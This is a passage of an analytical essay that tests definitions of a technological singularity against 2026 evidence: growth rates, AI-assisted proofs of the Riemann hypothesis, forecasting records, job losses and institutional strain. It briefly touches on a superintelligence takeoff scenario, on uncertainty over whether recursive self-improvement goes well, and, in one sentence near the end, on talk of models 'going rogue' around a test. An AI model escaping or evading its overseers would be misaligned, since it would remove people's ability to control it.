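The measure that passed is also doubtful, because the author compared hyperbolas with one another and with straight lines, but not with an exponential. Suppose a journal prints 100 papers on a subject in 2021, 200 in 2023 and 400 in 2025, which is ordinary exponential growth. The hyperbola 2,400/(2029 − t) − 200 passes exactly through all three points, so the test would indicate a singularity in 2029. If the journal prints 800 papers in 2027, fitting the latest three figures moves the singularity to 2031. As long as this growth continues, the predicted date will stay four years after the latest figure, just as the knee moves with the edge of the graph.

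The essay acknowledges much of this. It lists the two data points and the test's ceiling among its caveats, and shows that without the papers there is no date. When a reader found errors in three of the test scores, the author corrected them, but the date did not change because the scores had never influenced it.

The author also reinterprets the date as the moment when people lose the ability to make coherent collective decisions about machines, and calls this a "social singularity", in a sense close to Jedlička's. This definition is institutional, but a count of papers is poor evidence that people have lost this ability, because researchers can become very excited about a subject while parliaments work as usual.

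### The economy and the pace of research

The world economy still grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Hanson's next jump would make it double within weeks or months. So if the pace definition refers to economic growth, the singularity has not begun. A few years of 20% growth, which doubles output in less than four years, would reverse this conclusion.

Altman gave a reason in December to distrust that measure. He expects AI to lower prices so much that GDP "may go down" while people live much better. For example, if AI made legal advice 99% cheaper and people bought ten times as much of it, they would spend 90% less on it. That drop affects GDP at current prices, but real GDP corrects for falling prices and would count the extra advice. Statisticians have more trouble valuing things nobody could buy before, such as a cure for the common cold, one of Altman's examples.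 Real GDP might therefore understate a boom made up mostly of new goods, but a doubling every few months would be hard to miss.

AI capabilities are improving much faster than the economy. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. In July 2026 they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, the takeoff would come between late 2027 and mid-2029, so by their estimate the fastest period of progress has not started.

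It's much easier to argue that mathematics has already passed the threshold. Häggström (2026) reports in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI announced 722 manuscripts, each of which solved a well-known open problem. He knows of nothing comparable in the history of mathematics. But mathematics is a small field that needs no factories, laboratories or permits, so it can speed up suddenly without changing the pace of life outside it.

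### Research that speeds itself up

Under the returns definition, it is unclear whether the singularity has begun, because existing estimates of r, the return on research, lie on both sides of 1. METR's finding that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace shows that AI is now helping to improve AI, but it doesn't show whether each improvement brings the next one sooner.

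Yudkowsky thinks the proof is a warning because the methods behind it should work for anything people can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Yudkowsky compares the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium, which can't yet be used in a weapon, though the same production line may eventually make uranium that can.

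Mathematical proofs are easier to test than results in AI research. A computer can check a proof step by step, whereas AI research needs experiments on scarce computers. Success in one field is therefore only moderate evidence of success in the other.

The companies could use their own records to determine whether the singularity in this sense has begun. It has if several successive doublings of software efficiency each took less time than the one before, while computing power stayed the same. It has not if the doublings took longer even as AI did more of the research.

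### Superhuman at what?

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, was the most famous open problem in mathematics from 1859 until November 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in about six weeks. He supplied the approach and guided the work to the right setting, but wrote that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. That is probably more Lean than people had ever written, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). Independent mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several proof-checking programs.

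No human had proved the Riemann Hypothesis in 167 years. But people are not in the position of Vinge's goldfish. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, expects mathematicians to succeed in understanding and rebuilding the ideas, though he thinks it will take years. That work has begun. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that within about a week, Luke Sernau and collaborators had a version with 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length.

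The evidence from forecasting is mixed. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI programs. The professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance, whereas in 2025 they had won clearly. But four of the ten professionals did better than every individual program, so the best programs had matched good forecasters without surpassing the best ones.

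In physics, GPT-6 Astra worked out the details of the proof for a step towards defining the Standard Model, the theory of the known particles, on a grid of points. The physicist Nathaniel Craig supplied a strategy and called the result more an answer in principle than in practice. VentureBeat concludes that people still decide what to work on and have to interpret the machines' results.

Superhuman intelligence has therefore not arrived by Good's standard or by Vinge's strictest one, which both require a machine that surpasses people in every kind of intellectual work. Musk's argument that "AI is already superhuman at many things" relies on too weak a test, because pocket calculators were superhuman at arithmetic decades ago.

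One sign that would reverse the verdict is that human help no longer improves an AI's results. For some years after Deep Blue's victory, a person working with a chess program could beat the same program playing alone, but later the person's input only made the play worse. If the same became true of choosing research problems, running companies and planning experiments, as well as proving theorems, it would be hard to deny that superhuman intelligence had arrived.

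### What forecasters missed

The most striking failed forecast of 2026 was about the Riemann hypothesis. In November 2025, the combined forecast on Metaculus, a website where people submit predictions, was that it would be solved in December 2059. The table compares this and some other dated forecasts with what happened.

| Forecast | When and by whom | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis solved | November 2025, Metaculus | 2059 | November 2026 |
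| Riemann hypothesis solved | July 2026, Metaculus | 2040s | November 2026 |
| Riemann hypothesis solved | November 2026, Metaculus | about 2035 | Within days |
| AI that works out novel insights | June 2025, Altman | 2026 | 2026 |
| AI with general human-level ability | 2024, Musk | 2025 | Not in 2025 |
| AI assistants come into their own | 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo | 2026 | 2026 |

The forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis were bad, but not quite as bad as they look. Only 21 people contributed to the one for 2059. Mowshowitz, who reports the two later figures, adds that many forecasters don't update their numbers, so the true expectation was somewhat earlier than 2035, though still well after 2026. Claude did no better when asked about the chance of a proof within 40 days. It gave 0.05% and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated.

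Most of these errors were underestimates. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against eighteen months of AI progress. The best geopolitical forecasters and the general public underestimated it more than AI experts did. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, but someone who expected their six-month promises to take six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

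A consistent error is different from unpredictability because it can be corrected. Forecasters who expected AI progress too late can move their dates earlier, whereas beyond a real horizon they would not know which way to move them. The leaders also had an advantage because they could see models their companies had not released, so some of what looked unpredictable to outsiders was known inside the companies.

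Forecasts about politics and culture have a worse record. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) reviewed *What 2026 Looks Like*, the 2021 essay by Kokotajlo that gave the last forecast in the table, and found that its technical claims mostly held up but its political and cultural ones mostly didn't. Nardo expects forecasts about AI to get worse as politics has more influence on how AI develops. That is plausible, but politics was hard to predict long before AI, so the decline would come from asking harder questions, not from a horizon.

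Within mathematics there may be something like a horizon. In a single week, the betting odds that P versus NP, the field's most important remaining problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5% to over 50%. Mowshowitz thinks the first figure was too low and the second an overreaction. At a dinner the night before he learned of the Riemann proof, Aaronson warned against assuming that a proof was still years away. AI had already proved a weaker version of the hypothesis, he said, so "who the hell knows what else is possible, and how quickly?" Yet when he told his wife that many of the smartest people he knew expected the end of the known world in 12 to 18 months, she replied that they should still fix the leak in their house.

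Her view fits the evidence better for everyday life. Good forecasters can still predict much about 2028, so the singularity has not begun under the unpredictability definition. It would have begun if their two-year forecasts, on a broad list of questions fixed in advance, were little better than guessing. Altman seems to agree that it hasn't begun, since he wants limits on AI so that "we can still understand and make good predictions about the future".

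### Jobs, peer review, courts and parliaments

Job losses to AI are real but still small compared with the whole workforce. In July 2026 ABC News reported thousands of job cuts attributed to AI, in industries including technology and airlines. American employers announced 1.1 million layoffs in 2025 and attributed about 55,000 of them (5%) to AI, according to figures in the essay that dates the singularity to a Tuesday. The essay also cites a finding that companies were making such cuts because of AI's potential, not its performance. Even if AI eliminated 2% of all jobs every year and nothing replaced them, it would take about 34 years to halve the workforce.

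Peer review is under more strain because it relies on experts to read a proof and vouch for it, and nobody is going to read 17 million lines of Lean. According to VentureBeat, peer review lags far behind machine checking, and the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, still listed the problem as open a week after the announcement. People have also begun to leave part of the reading to AI. When Anthropic published a proof in November that two classes of algebraic problems differ, only AI had judged whether the computer-checked statements matched the mathematical claims. Peer review is losing some of its function here, but people still control it because journals and the Clay Institute can wait for an explanation that mathematicians understand.

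Courts can still compel AI companies to pay. When authors sued Anthropic over pirated books, it agreed to settle for $1.5 billion. Parliaments and governments look weaker. The European Union put off its rules for high-risk AI until 2027, and an American executive order of June 2026 only requests that companies share their models with the government before releasing them widely. The Tuesday essay treats such delays as institutional failure, but a legislature that chooses to wait still has the power to act. The essay also says that trust collapses when governments can't keep up, but the figure it gives, 56%, is for trust in AI.

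Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google wrote in August that democracies, economies and legal systems weren't built to absorb AI at its present rate. He may well be right, but institutions can survive strain. The state, law, markets, paid work and the family all still exist in recognizably their present forms, so the singularity has not begun under Shanahan's literal definition or Ulam's. People can also still direct all five, so it has not begun under the control-based definition either.

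The conclusion about control is the least certain of these because hardly anyone tests it. It would change for at least one institution if a government ordered its tax office or courts to stop using AI and found that nobody could carry out the order. The singularity would be a failure like this in most of institutions' main jobs, across most of the world.

### Who gains from saying so

Musk's announcement in January came as xAI closed a $20 billion funding round. Electrek (2026) notes that he had predicted human-level general AI by 2025, moved the date to 2026 when that prediction failed, and was running a car company with falling sales. Investors have also put hundreds of millions of dollars into the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, and such companies are worth more if self-improvement is close.

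Altman needs investors to expect an enormous change and voters to stay calm about it, and the title "Gentle singularity" serves both aims. The newsletter article *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public* calls him "hardly a disinterested observer" and sees his title as an attempt to persuade. On the July podcast he also described some rival companies' visions of the future as "quite terrifying", which makes his own sound safer. Riemer and Peter add that talk of models going rogue distracts from OpenAI's failure to secure its test.

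The sceptics have interests too. Jackson's firm advises companies on technology, and he recommends that they focus on deploying it with the right governance. Riemer and Peter say the world needs education most of all, and the University of Sydney reprinted their article with an offer of custom courses below it. An AI company that feared regulation could also profit from denying that anything unusual was happening.

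These interests help explain why people choose the word, but they are weak evidence about what AI can do. Company leaders had the strongest motive to exaggerate, yet in Todd's comparison their predictions were still closer to what happened than those of forecasters with nothing to sell. Altman's statement in December is harder to explain by self-interest. He said he wasn't very confident that full recursive self-improvement would go well for people, and that limiting how fast and how far it goes matters more than giving everyone access to the models. Such limits would slow his company, although they could also stop a competitor from overtaking it.
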